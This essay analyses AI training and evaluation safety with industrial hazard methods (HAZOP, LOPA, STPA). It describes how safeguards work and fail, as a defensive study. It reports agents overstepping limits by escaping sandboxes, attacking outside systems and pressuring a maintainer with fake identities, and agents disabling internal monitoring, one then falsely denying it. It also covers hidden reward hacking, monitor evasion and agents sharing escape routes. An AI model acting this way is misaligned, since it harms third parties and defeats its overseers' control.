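| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would show a fall of about 10 percent while hacking rose by a quarter. The features are only an indirect measure, and the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the figures could be quite different elsewhere. The direction matches the warning in MIRI's essay about evident failures becoming hidden ones.

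A guideword study would have had a good chance with this one. The grader and reward node is clearly in scope, and "as well as" leads directly to the deviation: the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the work. The cause was in the way Google had set up the reward, so an engineer could have found it before launch by tracing which parts of the model's output each penalty depends on. It was credible too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes repeated accidents of the same kind at another leading developer. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

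It is less certain how the study would have ranked this deviation. Someone unfamiliar with the problem might see a penalty on bad reasoning as extra protection. The severity also depends on how much the company relies on reading the model's reasoning. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic did not rely on this much in its risk report, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority there. A team at such a company could have found the deviation, judged the consequence minor by the company's own standards, and recommended no action.

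### Internet access without instructions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in July 2026, in which agents had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

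In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm and warns against drawing general rates from a few events under unusual conditions.

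According to a notice by OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It included no rules for using the internet. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but neither the prompt nor the network settings fully reflected that limit.

For a HAZOP, this failure is different from those at OpenAI and Google. The guidewords would not have helped at first, because "more internet use than intended" is meaningless until somebody states the intended use. The step before them might have helped, because to study the node a team would have had to write something like *The agent uses the internet only to download tools.* Applying "other than" to that sentence leads quickly to an agent that sends messages or creates accounts, and the team would then ask what would stop it.

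The cause was certainly knowable, since AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The obstacle was recognizing it as credible. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A HAZOP done for the earlier models would probably have recorded the same judgment, and the decision would have looked well documented even after it was out of date.

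Better instructions may not have been enough either, because a statement of intent helps a HAZOP team find deviations but is weak protection against an agent with a reason to deviate. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. But some agents went outside even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. ExploitGym's instructions stated the intent by telling agents to use only one specific flaw, and Wijk and colleagues describe the enormous effort agents made to get around this.

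OpenAI's notice also covers a simpler case at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Irregular meant to isolate its exercise from the internet and told the models they had no access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one. "More reachable destinations" covers the open connection, and a test before launch would have found it, as one did with Amazon's mislabeled sandboxes. The matching name is harder to anticipate, but a team that closed the connection would not have needed to, because the name was harmless without internet access.

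### Warnings that reached somebody

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These are separate failures, and a hazard study mainly addresses the first.

Agents wrote the first known file to the package service on April 20, but OpenAI found it only in its later investigation. OpenAI also missed the rise in the more serious kind of unauthorized communication during training. From July 8 to July 19, it missed the new message board and the attack. Better hazard identification could have helped in each case, mostly by making it clear to the monitoring team what to look for.

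The alert of June 27 is different because responders found the essential facts during their investigation. They knew that agents from the ExploitGym run were using the package service to send messages and move through the network, and a guideword could have added little to that. But they lacked a reason to treat it as an emergency. An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed like a sign that the test was working. Supervisors at Buncefield had a similar problem with their sticking gauge.

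A hazard study could have helped on June 27 only if it had already settled what staff should do. The "late" row might have led the company to decide beforehand that any movement outside the sandbox stops the run, whatever the agents' task. The person on call that weekend would then not have had to weigh an expensive evaluation against an unclear risk. Stopping might not have prevented the later attack, since the habits were already in the model and the second flaw was still in the service. But it would have given OpenAI two weeks to study the message board before agents broke into Hugging Face.

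The restart on July 7 falls between the two kinds of failure. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says neither its existence nor its significance was apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Something similar had happened to the insurer's flood warning at Arkema. The repairs of July 5 and 6 dealt with the takeover that had caused the outage but not with the messages, and agents found another way to exchange them through the same service within about a day of the restart.

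A HAZOP would have had its best chance here. By Primatech's estimate, a team could have gone through the rebuilt package service in an afternoon. The guide word "as well as" would have prompted the team to ask what else the service could carry. More importantly, the meeting would have brought together the June responders, the engineers who rebuilt the service and someone with authority over the restart. The Grindsted team learned the importance of this from its partly fixed valve.

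OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. It says its current monitor would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate already knowing what the agents had done. An earlier page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and on June 27 the staff had an alert, a correct explanation of it and two weeks to act.

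## Counting protection layers in a training run

On September 20, 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a sandbox that should have kept it offline. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

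*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since it announced security improvements in August. The company had more safeguards in place than in July, and layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way to estimate how much each one reduced the risk.

### September 20, part by part

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) draws on OpenAI's own report to describe an agent in training that had to work out who wrote a public blog post from biographical details and other clues. The agent's search tool kept returning unrelated material. The agent tried the big search engines directly and found them blocked, then kept looking until it found a gap in the network restrictions that let it question a public chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the author,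 and four asked how to search the web, open websites or find another way out of the sandbox. The answers were mostly unhelpful, and the agent told its user that it could not identify the author.

Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is an argument for why the work can go ahead safely. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. LOPA would treat the network restrictions as one layer and the monitoring as the start of another. A shutdown system for a training run needs the same three parts as the one on a gasoline tank:

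| Part | In the training run | On September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A monitor of the agent's behavior | Raised an alert |
| Logic | An automatic rule, or a person, decides whether to stop the run | The person was unsure |
| Final element | A mechanism that halts the run | Worked when staff used it by hand |

The automatic stop failed somewhere between the alert and the halt, but OpenAI's account of the shutdown repairs is too brief for outsiders to tell whether the logic or the final element was at fault. The calculation is the same either way, because the layer needs the sensor, the logic and the final element to all work. The stop should get no credit as a protection layer until OpenAI has repaired and tested it.

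The monitor partly worked as a sensor. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, puts its alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query. But when OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Some had received a reply that the outside service had shut down, and the monitor had sometimes treated that reply as a sign that the agent had failed to get out. OpenAI had configured a separate detector for unusual network traffic to skip this environment, so the detector's PFD there was 1.

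Whether staff can be credited as a protection layer depends on which accident the analyst is considering. If the accident is an agent contacting an outside system, staff get no credit, because the alert came after the contact. If it is an agent breaking into an outside system, two and a half hours might be soon enough. In July, by OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers about 88 hours after regaining internet access. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. More capable agents would probably be faster, so a credit based on July's pace could soon be out of date.

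An analyst might also be tempted to credit two shutdown layers, one automatic and one manual. But both depend on the same monitor. Suppose the monitor misses one event in ten, the automatic stop fails one time in ten, and staff fail to act in time one time in ten. If the analyst treats the two as separate layers, each has a PFD of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the chance that both fail appears to be:

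0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036

With a shared monitor, the correct figure is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109

The real protection is three times weaker than the multiplication suggests, and even this assumes that the automatic stop and the staff fail independently. They did not fail independently on September 20. OpenAI's report attributes "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" to the failure of the automatic stop. Staff who expect a serious alert to end the run automatically may assume that a run still going is allowed to continue.

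A monitor also has to keep working when the agent tries to disable it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled part of its internal monitoring (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. Under LOPA's rules, a monitor that the agent can switch off gets no credit, because the agent could both start the accident and remove the safeguard.

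The final element poses its own difficulty because, as experts cited by Stan point out, large models run in data centers built to avoid single points of failure. That design helps a training job survive when a machine breaks, but it can also make the job harder to stop on purpose.

### Five hundred demands

All the figures in the next example are invented. Suppose a training run has 5 million rollouts, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tests the boundary of its sandbox:

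5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 500 demands

The accident is an agent reaching an outside system. Three layers could prevent it:

- A second model reads each command before it runs and blocks prohibited ones (PFD 0.1).
- The sandbox's own network rules refuse the connection (PFD 0.1).
- A firewall around the whole cluster refuses it (PFD 0.01).

Similar layers exist in practice. OpenAI offers its customers a mode in which another model reviews risky commands. Since July, it has also been adding separate network controls at the sandbox and cluster levels. The monitor that pages staff is not on the list because it acts too late to prevent contact.

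If the layers are independent, the expected number of breaches is:

500 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.05

A company that did 20 such runs would expect one breach.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the failures have a common cause. For example, all three layers might read the same list of approved destinations, so one wrong entry would open all of them. The beta factor is simplest for identical parts, but these layers have different PFDs, so the analyst has to choose a typical value. One choice is the geometric mean:

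(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0464

The chance that a common cause defeats all three layers is then 0.1 × 0.0464 = 0.00464. Adding the chance that they fail separately gives:

500 × (0.00464 + 0.0001) ≈ 2.4 breaches

The result is 47 times higher than before, although every layer is as good as it was.

If all three layers fail together on 0.00464 of demands, however, as the geometric mean implies, then nearly half of the firewall's failures must be shared, not 10 percent. Applying the 10 percent to the firewall's own PFD gives 500 × (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.55 breaches. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, and nobody has the data to choose between them. An upper limit is easier to defend. All three layers can't fail together more often than the firewall fails, so the expected number of breaches is at most 500 × 0.01 = 5. An analyst who knows nothing about how the failures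 are related could reasonably report a range from 0.05 to 5.

The number of demands matters as much as the layers. After July, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for a coding product reduced this to less than 1 percent of the original rate. A reduction to 1 percent here would leave five demands and lower the estimate from 2.4 breaches to 0.024. But a developer that wants to measure a model's full ability may leave such instructions out, as OpenAI did. Training can also raise the rate. If rewards for probing made it ten times as common, the run would have 5,000 demands and about 24 expected breaches.

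Real demand rates are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives related counts from a search the company ran after its Claude models gained access to outside systems during evaluations. A scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

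Four in 481 million is an accident rate of about one in 120 million. To estimate the demand rate, Anthropic would also need to count the attempts that failed. The incidents are better evidence about common causes than about demand rates. The four failures were related, since all of them happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where Claude had been told it had no internet access but a configuration mistake had given it some.

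### A demand every 100 minutes

At 6,000 rollouts an hour, as in the earlier invented run, 5 million rollouts take 833 hours, or about 35 days. The 500 demands then come every 100 minutes on average, and PFD can be badly misleading at that rate because it suits rare demands.

A PFD of 0.01 could describe two different firewalls. One lets through 1 percent of attempts, at random. The other works perfectly until someone changes a setting, then stays open for 1 percent of the run, a little over eight hours. On average, five attempts get past either firewall, but the first firewall's failures are scattered over five weeks, while the second lets through every agent that tries it during one night. A test before launch would probably find nothing wrong with either.

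Staff at a gasoline depot test the shutoff much more often than it is needed to stop an overfill, so they have a good chance of finding a fault first. In this run, about 100 demands would occur between weekly tests. But frequent testing is easy in software. A program inside a sandbox could try a forbidden connection every five minutes and pause the run if it got through. A firewall that failed open would stay open for five minutes at most, and the chance of a demand in that time is about 5 percent. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this general kind. AI developers have an advantage here, since chemical plants can't test a relief valve every five minutes, but a probe can detect only the gaps it tests.

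The rating for frequent demands, measured in dangerous failures per hour, does not solve the problem. Even its lowest level, SIL 1, allows at most ten dangerous failures per million hours. A company would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure to show this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone. The run lasts 35 days, and the agent changes during it.

### Agents that look for the gap

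These calculations treat a failure as something that happens to a safeguard. An agent that wants to get out may instead find a weakness that was there all along. The argument against using PFDs for such agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A PFD describes failures that happen by chance, at a rate that doesn't depend on who or what tests the safeguard.
2. Capable agents search for standing gaps, and may share the ones they find.
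3. Once agents know about a gap, the safeguard fails whenever they use it.
4. Therefore, a safeguard's past failure rate does not predict its future one.

Suppose the three layers share a gap, and each agent that tests the boundary has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. On average, the first success comes at the hundredth attempt, about a week into the run. After 99 failures, a statistician could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of attempts succeed. But if the next agent succeeds and leaves a note for the others, or the learner reinforces what it did, the remaining 400 attempts may all succeed. The 3 percent estimate was fair for the first week, but it doesn't predict what happens after the first success.

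The second premise has strong support. On September 20, the agent kept looking for a way out after its direct connections failed, and it used its new outside contact to ask about others. In July, agents shared their discoveries through the message board. Discoveries can also pass between different models and across weeks. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

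Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Cotra said the developer can harden the sandbox, but six months later the agents will be much more capable, and if they still have the same motivations, they will look for the remaining holes.

The first premise is too strong. PFDs at real plants already include lasting gaps that people have made, such as an isolation valve left closed or the missing padlock on Buncefield's switch. Gasoline does not search for these gaps, but burglars do search for unlocked windows, and insurers still predict burglaries from past rates because next year's burglars are much like this year's. A failure rate can be useful even against something that searches, as long as the searcher's skills and knowledge stay roughly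 the same.

An agent's skills don't stay constant during a training run, because the purpose of the run is to improve them. A failure rate measured on one checkpoint may therefore be informative about the next few hours or days, but it can't support a forecast for the whole run. This is enough to rule out the usual practice of taking a probability of failure on demand (PFD) from a table.

### Measuring instead of borrowing

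A defender of LOPA could accept this and propose a different way to get the numbers. The developer would repeatedly ask its current model to break out of the sandbox, use a cautious upper bound instead of a best estimate, and count only safeguards that are physically or structurally separate from the agent and from one another.

The testing part is already becoming normal. OpenAI is using its own models to test its sandboxes, and it made more adversarial testing a condition for ending the pause that followed September 20. The number of tests needed is easy to calculate. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the PFD is roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

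| PFD to support | Attempts needed, all failing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 |

A developer whose platform handles millions of sandboxes a day should be able to run even 30,000 attempts. This rule is too rough for the three failed attempts that followed the July repairs. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), gives an upper bound of 0.63, so three failures are almost no evidence that a barrier works.

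It is easier to run many attempts than to make them independent. If one checkpoint makes 300 attempts but tries only a dozen different approaches, the evidence is closer to 12 attempts than 300, and it supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.2. A later checkpoint may also try an approach that the earlier one didn't. Testers can partly compensate by giving the model more help than it would have in the run, such as diagrams of the network or extra time. If it still fails, the developer has a margin, although nobody knows how many weeks of training that margin covers.

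Reporting bounds is more honest, but the result is usually less welcome. In the invented run, a cautious analyst would credit only the firewall and report up to five breaches. The firewall alone would need a PFD of 0.0001 to bring that figure back down to 0.05. A company that wanted permission to start the run would have a strong incentive to go back to multiplying PFDs.

Structural separation is the best part of the reply. If a sandbox runs on machines with no connection to the outside, either directly or through another service, an agent has no route out, however cleverly it searches. The analyst then has to establish whether the separation is real, which engineers can check by inspection, instead of estimating how often it fails. Similarly, a control that stops a run by cutting power to a group of machines from a separate system is more convincing than a command sent over a network that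 the agents can reach.

Full separation, though, would keep agents from installing packages and reading web pages, which is how they learn useful work. After September 20, OpenAI described two independent layers of blocking, with the affected service limited to approved destinations. This opening is narrower and probably much safer, but agents can still probe it. Labels can also be wrong, as Amazon's engineers found with their six sandboxes.

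The reply therefore only partly defends LOPA, because testing can show that a safeguard is bad much more reliably than it can show that the safeguard will stay good. The objection does not affect the independence check, however. An analyst can see that an automatic stop and a manual stop depend on the same monitor without knowing the PFD of either.

### What is known about the monitors

A monitor can't be fully separate from the agents, because it has to read what they do. Any credit for it must come from evidence that it works.

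OpenAI estimates that its newer monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which is encouraging but limited evidence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that no such monitor was running on those evaluations, so the estimate mainly shows that the July activity was recognizable. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this behavior, so the estimate may be weaker evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar behavior.

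Another of OpenAI's tests has the same limitation. It replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved while working inside the company, but with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a model's unsuccessful and unjustified attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. The harm was small, but a LOPA counts such an attempt as a demand. The September 20 monitor had a similar fault, because it discounted attempts that gained the agent nothing useful. A company that grades events by their results will undercount attempts and so underestimate how often its other layers have to work.

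Searching transcripts after the fact can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It relied on AI agents to find the transcripts with possible internet access, and they overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect review of the 141,000 would have missed this incident, because that set was not among them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

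Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats asynchronous monitoring, which happens after or alongside the activity, separately from blocking measures such as sandboxes. LOPA needs the same distinction, because a monitor that reads a transcript the next morning can't prevent what happened overnight. The report's argument resembles a LOPA in words rather than numbers. It calls severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely," and a catastrophe from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated." If "somewhat likely" means about 60 percent, the safeguards together have a PFD of 0.4. In a LOPA, a single layer would normally need a PFD of 0.1 or lower, so most of the reassurance has to come from the claim that the model is unlikely to be misaligned.

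METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar view of the safeguards. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

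A model's limited capability protects against every kind of accident, but it is an awkward safeguard to rely on because the purpose of a training run is to make the model more capable. As capability increases, every other layer is likely to weaken too, since a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in the network and getting past a monitor.

The UK AI Security Institute has found signs of the second effect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so the result shows what they can do, not how often they would try. Even so, a PFD measured for a monitor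 this year could be too low for the next model. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### When alignment methods fail together

Developers also try to reduce the number of demands by training models not to misbehave, usually with several methods at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether this gives real redundancy by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes (conditions under which a technique may not provide safety) to see how much the failure modes overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all of them would be no safer than using one.

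Suppose each of two methods fails on one model in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both methods fail on one model in 100. If both methods depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could defeat both, and they could fail together on as many as one model in ten. Dung and Mai's comparison is conceptual, so it can identify shared weaknesses but can't supply a beta factor. Measuring one would require many models that had failed in known ways, and developers have few of these and good reasons not to make more.

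The events of September 20 are a small piece of evidence. OpenAI's report states that the reward signal "already correctly penalized this behavior," but the agent did it anyway. The penalty, the network restrictions, the traffic detector and the automatic stop all failed in the same incident, and OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model. If each layer fails independently one time in ten, all four fail together on one demand in 10,000. With enough demands this would eventually happen by chance, and OpenAI has not published the number of demands. But the failures of the network restrictions and the detector may well have had a common cause, because staff who believe that an environment has no way out have little reason to point a detector at it.

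## Hazards without a deviation: the case for STPA

Part of the delay on September 20 occurred because OpenAI's staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, even though they had a correct alert. A HAZOP team or a LOPA analyst could record that uncertainty as a cause if they thought of it, but neither method requires them to ask what the person in charge believes or where that belief came from.

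Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards that can arise without a deviation. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed it since 2004 for systems that combine software, machines and people. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not any part has failed. According to Leveson's *STPA Primer* (2013), traditional methods rest on reliability theory, which is about parts failing, while STPA rests on systems theory, which is about how parts interact.

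This contrast is a little unfair to HAZOP, which has always covered skipped steps and wrong deliveries as well as broken parts. Leveson's objection is more persuasive against HAZOP's three premises.

### Where the premises fail

HAZOP is based on the assumption that accidents begin as deviations from the design intent. In the invented training run, the intent is for staff to receive an alert within 30 minutes and pause the run within another 30. Suppose an agent gets out of its sandbox at 2:00, reaches another company's server at 2:20 and copies its files at 2:45. Staff receive the alert at 2:30 and pause the run at 3:00, both on time. Applying the guideword "late" therefore doesn't reveal the hazard, because the fault is in the time limit itself.

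Thomas's MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, lists flawed requirements among the causes that older techniques such as fault trees overlook. When an engineer reads out the intent, a good HAZOP leader might well question the hour, but verifying the intent is not formally part of the study.

HAZOP also assumes that someone can state the intent. STPA starts from the outcomes a company cannot accept, so nobody has to describe everything a good rollout does. "Agents must not contact outside systems" is a usable limit for all 10,000 tasks in the invented run. But like the written limits on what an agent may touch, it does not help with the quality or honesty of the work.

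Leveson's objection is strongest against the assumption that a team can examine a system node by node. Suppose the monitor raises a correct alert and the training software obeys every command, but the manager who connects them thinks the alert is about a broken package service. Each node meets its intent, and the mistake is in the information that passed between them. The "global" nodes that Primatech recommends partly address this, but a team still has to guess which combinations to examine.

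### Resuming a run too soon

The example below applies STPA's four steps to a single command, "resume training," issued after staff have paused the invented run because of a network traffic alert.

*Defining the losses and hazards.* A loss is an outcome that the company or others affected cannot accept. Here it is damage to somebody else's systems. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to the loss in bad enough circumstances. Here it is that agents are running while they have a route to outside systems. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that agents must not run while they have such a route.

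The analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A training manager tells the training software to start, pause or resume, and the software controls the agents. Information returns through the monitor and the on-call staff. STPA calls anyone or anything that gives commands a *controller*. Every controller has a way of deciding what to do and a *process model*, which is its beliefs about what it controls.

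*Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst asks the same four questions about every command.

| Could it cause a hazard if the command… | "Resume training" |
|---|---|
| is missing? | Not directly, though a long pause after a false alarm may make staff reluctant to pause next time |
| is given? | Yes, if nobody has tested the new network settings |
| comes too early, too late or out of order? | Yes, if the manager resumes before anyone understands the cause of the alert |
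| ends too soon or lasts too long? | Not for a single command, but a trial restart could run past its time limit |

*Find the loss scenarios.* The analyst asks why a sensible manager would resume too early, and how the same hazard could arise even if the manager decided correctly. Thomas later sorted the possibilities into four classes, which Carlucci and colleagues use in their study of coding agents. For this command they might be:

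- The manager has the right information and decides badly. The incident report says "cause unknown," but the run is expensive and a release date is close.
- The information is wrong or missing. The manager hears that engineers have repaired the package service and assumes the matter is closed. The responders who saw agents exchanging messages told a different team.
- The decision is right but does not take effect. The manager keeps the run paused, but software that restarts jobs after a machine failure treats the pause as a failure.
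- The command works but the system responds differently than expected. Engineers have closed the route they knew about and the manager resumes, but notes from earlier agents are still in shared storage and describe another one.

The missing information resembles what OpenAI described about its July restart. Each scenario also needs a different fix. Someone outside the project could approve the restart, the original responders could confirm that the repair covers what they saw, pausing the run could also disable automatic restarts, and engineers could empty the shared storage.

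The HAZOP worksheet for the invented run missed this command because its monitoring and shutdown node had parameters for the time and authority to stop, but none for restarting. A team that had listed "conditions for restart" as a parameter could have applied the guide word "before" to it and found the same problem. STPA makes the omission less likely because the analyst starts by listing commands.

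### What STPA has found in AI systems

In 2024, *From Silos to Systems*, the source of the drug-dosing study, examined whether STPA needed changes for machine learning. It covered the system that chooses insulin doses, a program that warns doctors of infections in premature babies, and an image generator that artists use for storyboards. The lead researcher met monthly with reinforcement-learning specialists for eight months to discuss the insulin system. For the image generator, the same researcher interviewed eight people and held a workshop for 15. The work produced nine control diagrams and a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

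PHASE keeps most of STPA but lets a part of the system be a controller in one setting and controlled in another. For example, if a hospital offers infection alerts as advice, doctors decide what to do with them, but if it requires doctors to follow the alerts, the program is in effect giving the orders. PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. Analysts had mostly used STPA on systems with fixed capabilities, so HAZOP is not the only method that has difficulty with a changing agent. One researcher did most of the analysis, and the study did not compare the results with another method's.

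*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* informally compares STPA with existing ways of finding hazards. AI companies say they find hazards through workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussion. The paper applies STPA to a situation from an existing safety case sketch, in which an AI agent doing research inside a company might leak the company's secret code. It begins with 18 hazards, focuses on one, and traces four unsafe control actions to their causes.

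The example most relevant to a training run is a shutdown that comes too late. Staff detect an attempted leak but let the agent continue because stopping it would halt important research. The analysis gives four reasons, none of which would appear in a list of broken parts: business goals conflict with security rules, staff wrongly believe that closer monitoring is enough, security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders, and decision-makers underestimate the damage.

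The comparison was easy to win because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The paper also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The HAZOP of the invented run had already listed reluctance to stop under the guideword "late." STPA adds a reason to keep asking why the manager is reluctant and who could overrule that person.

The paper's evidence on how much effort STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." This is a judgment in hindsight, and one of the two people who wrote up the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook, but the pilot still suggests that a small study can be useful.

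Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, built a list of prompts for other analysts. (STAMP is the accident model behind STPA.) They examined how each part of the simplest control loop, in which people oversee a system containing an AI, could contribute to a loss of control. Six of the 16 scenarios in the main text concern false beliefs. For example, staff may underestimate the AI's capabilities and choose safeguards for a weaker model. In other scenarios, the AI acts faster than people can respond, or a company becomes complacent and relaxes its rules after a period without incidents that was partly due to luck.

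Barrett and colleagues tried the list of prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found that many of them applied. They did not test whether analysts find more hazards with the list than without it. Their study covers only systems in operation, not training, and excludes interactions among several agents. Barrett and colleagues compare the prompts to guidewords. STPA's four questions are so general that AI analysts seem to want something more specific, much as Chambers did when adding "overconfidence" and "drift" to HAZOP.

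### Controls with nobody in charge

Besides their objection about design intent, Carlucci and colleagues say that HAZOP does not assume "adversarial dynamics," meaning an agent that works against its safeguards. A cyber HAZOP partly answers this objection. They studied a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents.

One of their three methods, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), works from a description of how an organization intends to control something, so an analyst can use it without seeing the real system. For each control, the analyst asks who exercises it, over what, and how that person learns the result. The description came from developers' safety frameworks and risk reports and from Californian and European law. The analysis covered 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Three patterns accounted for most of the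 missing controllers:

- *Nobody named to act.* The documents do not say who maintains the policy on what a model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk and writes the quarterly summaries that California requires, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents to the regulator.
- *Nobody named to maintain the rules.* Access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of code changes and sandboxes all enforce a policy. The documents describe the enforcement but not who writes the policy, so exceptions could accumulate without anyone reviewing the total.
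- *Authority to expand but not to cut back.* A named safety officer can approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. The documents name no one who can withdraw or narrow that use.

People inside the companies may be doing all these jobs, but outsiders cannot tell. The public record does not show who may pause a training run, let alone who may resume one.

The STPA part of the study identified eight hazards and examined seven commands, from which it derived 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios were too detailed to use, so the researchers merged them into roughly 30 general types (the final list has 35). In one example, safety staff shut down an agent only after it has produced something harmful, because approval takes too long or the signal is waiting in a queue. The one-hour limit in the invented run has the same weakness, since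 the correct command arrives too late to help.

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work in which nothing fails. It asks what happens when several people or systems each vary a little within acceptable limits, and the variations add up. The study modeled six functions, such as writing code and monitoring agents, and found four patterns:

- Permission exceptions accumulate and staff remove monitoring rules that have caught nothing, so several safeguards weaken together.
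- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitor still has settings for the old one.
- Code written by agents becomes the standard by which reviewers judge later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up confirming the explanation.

The problem with a new model would be more persistent in a training run. The learner in the invented run updates the agent 15 times an hour, while the monitor might keep the same settings for weeks. Each update is small, so there is no obvious moment to recheck the monitor.

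FRAM has a limitation similar to the one that counted against HAZOP. It assumes that people and systems do their best under imperfect conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitor would violate this assumption. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently.

### How strong is the evidence that STPA finds more?

All these results depend on what the analysts put in their diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazards from the same documents. For example, one of their safety constraints forbids restarting a model until staff have validated the safeguards, but "resume" is not among the seven commands they examined, so they never applied the four questions to it. They also used language models to draft the loss scenarios and sort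 them into types. They checked the drafts but warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

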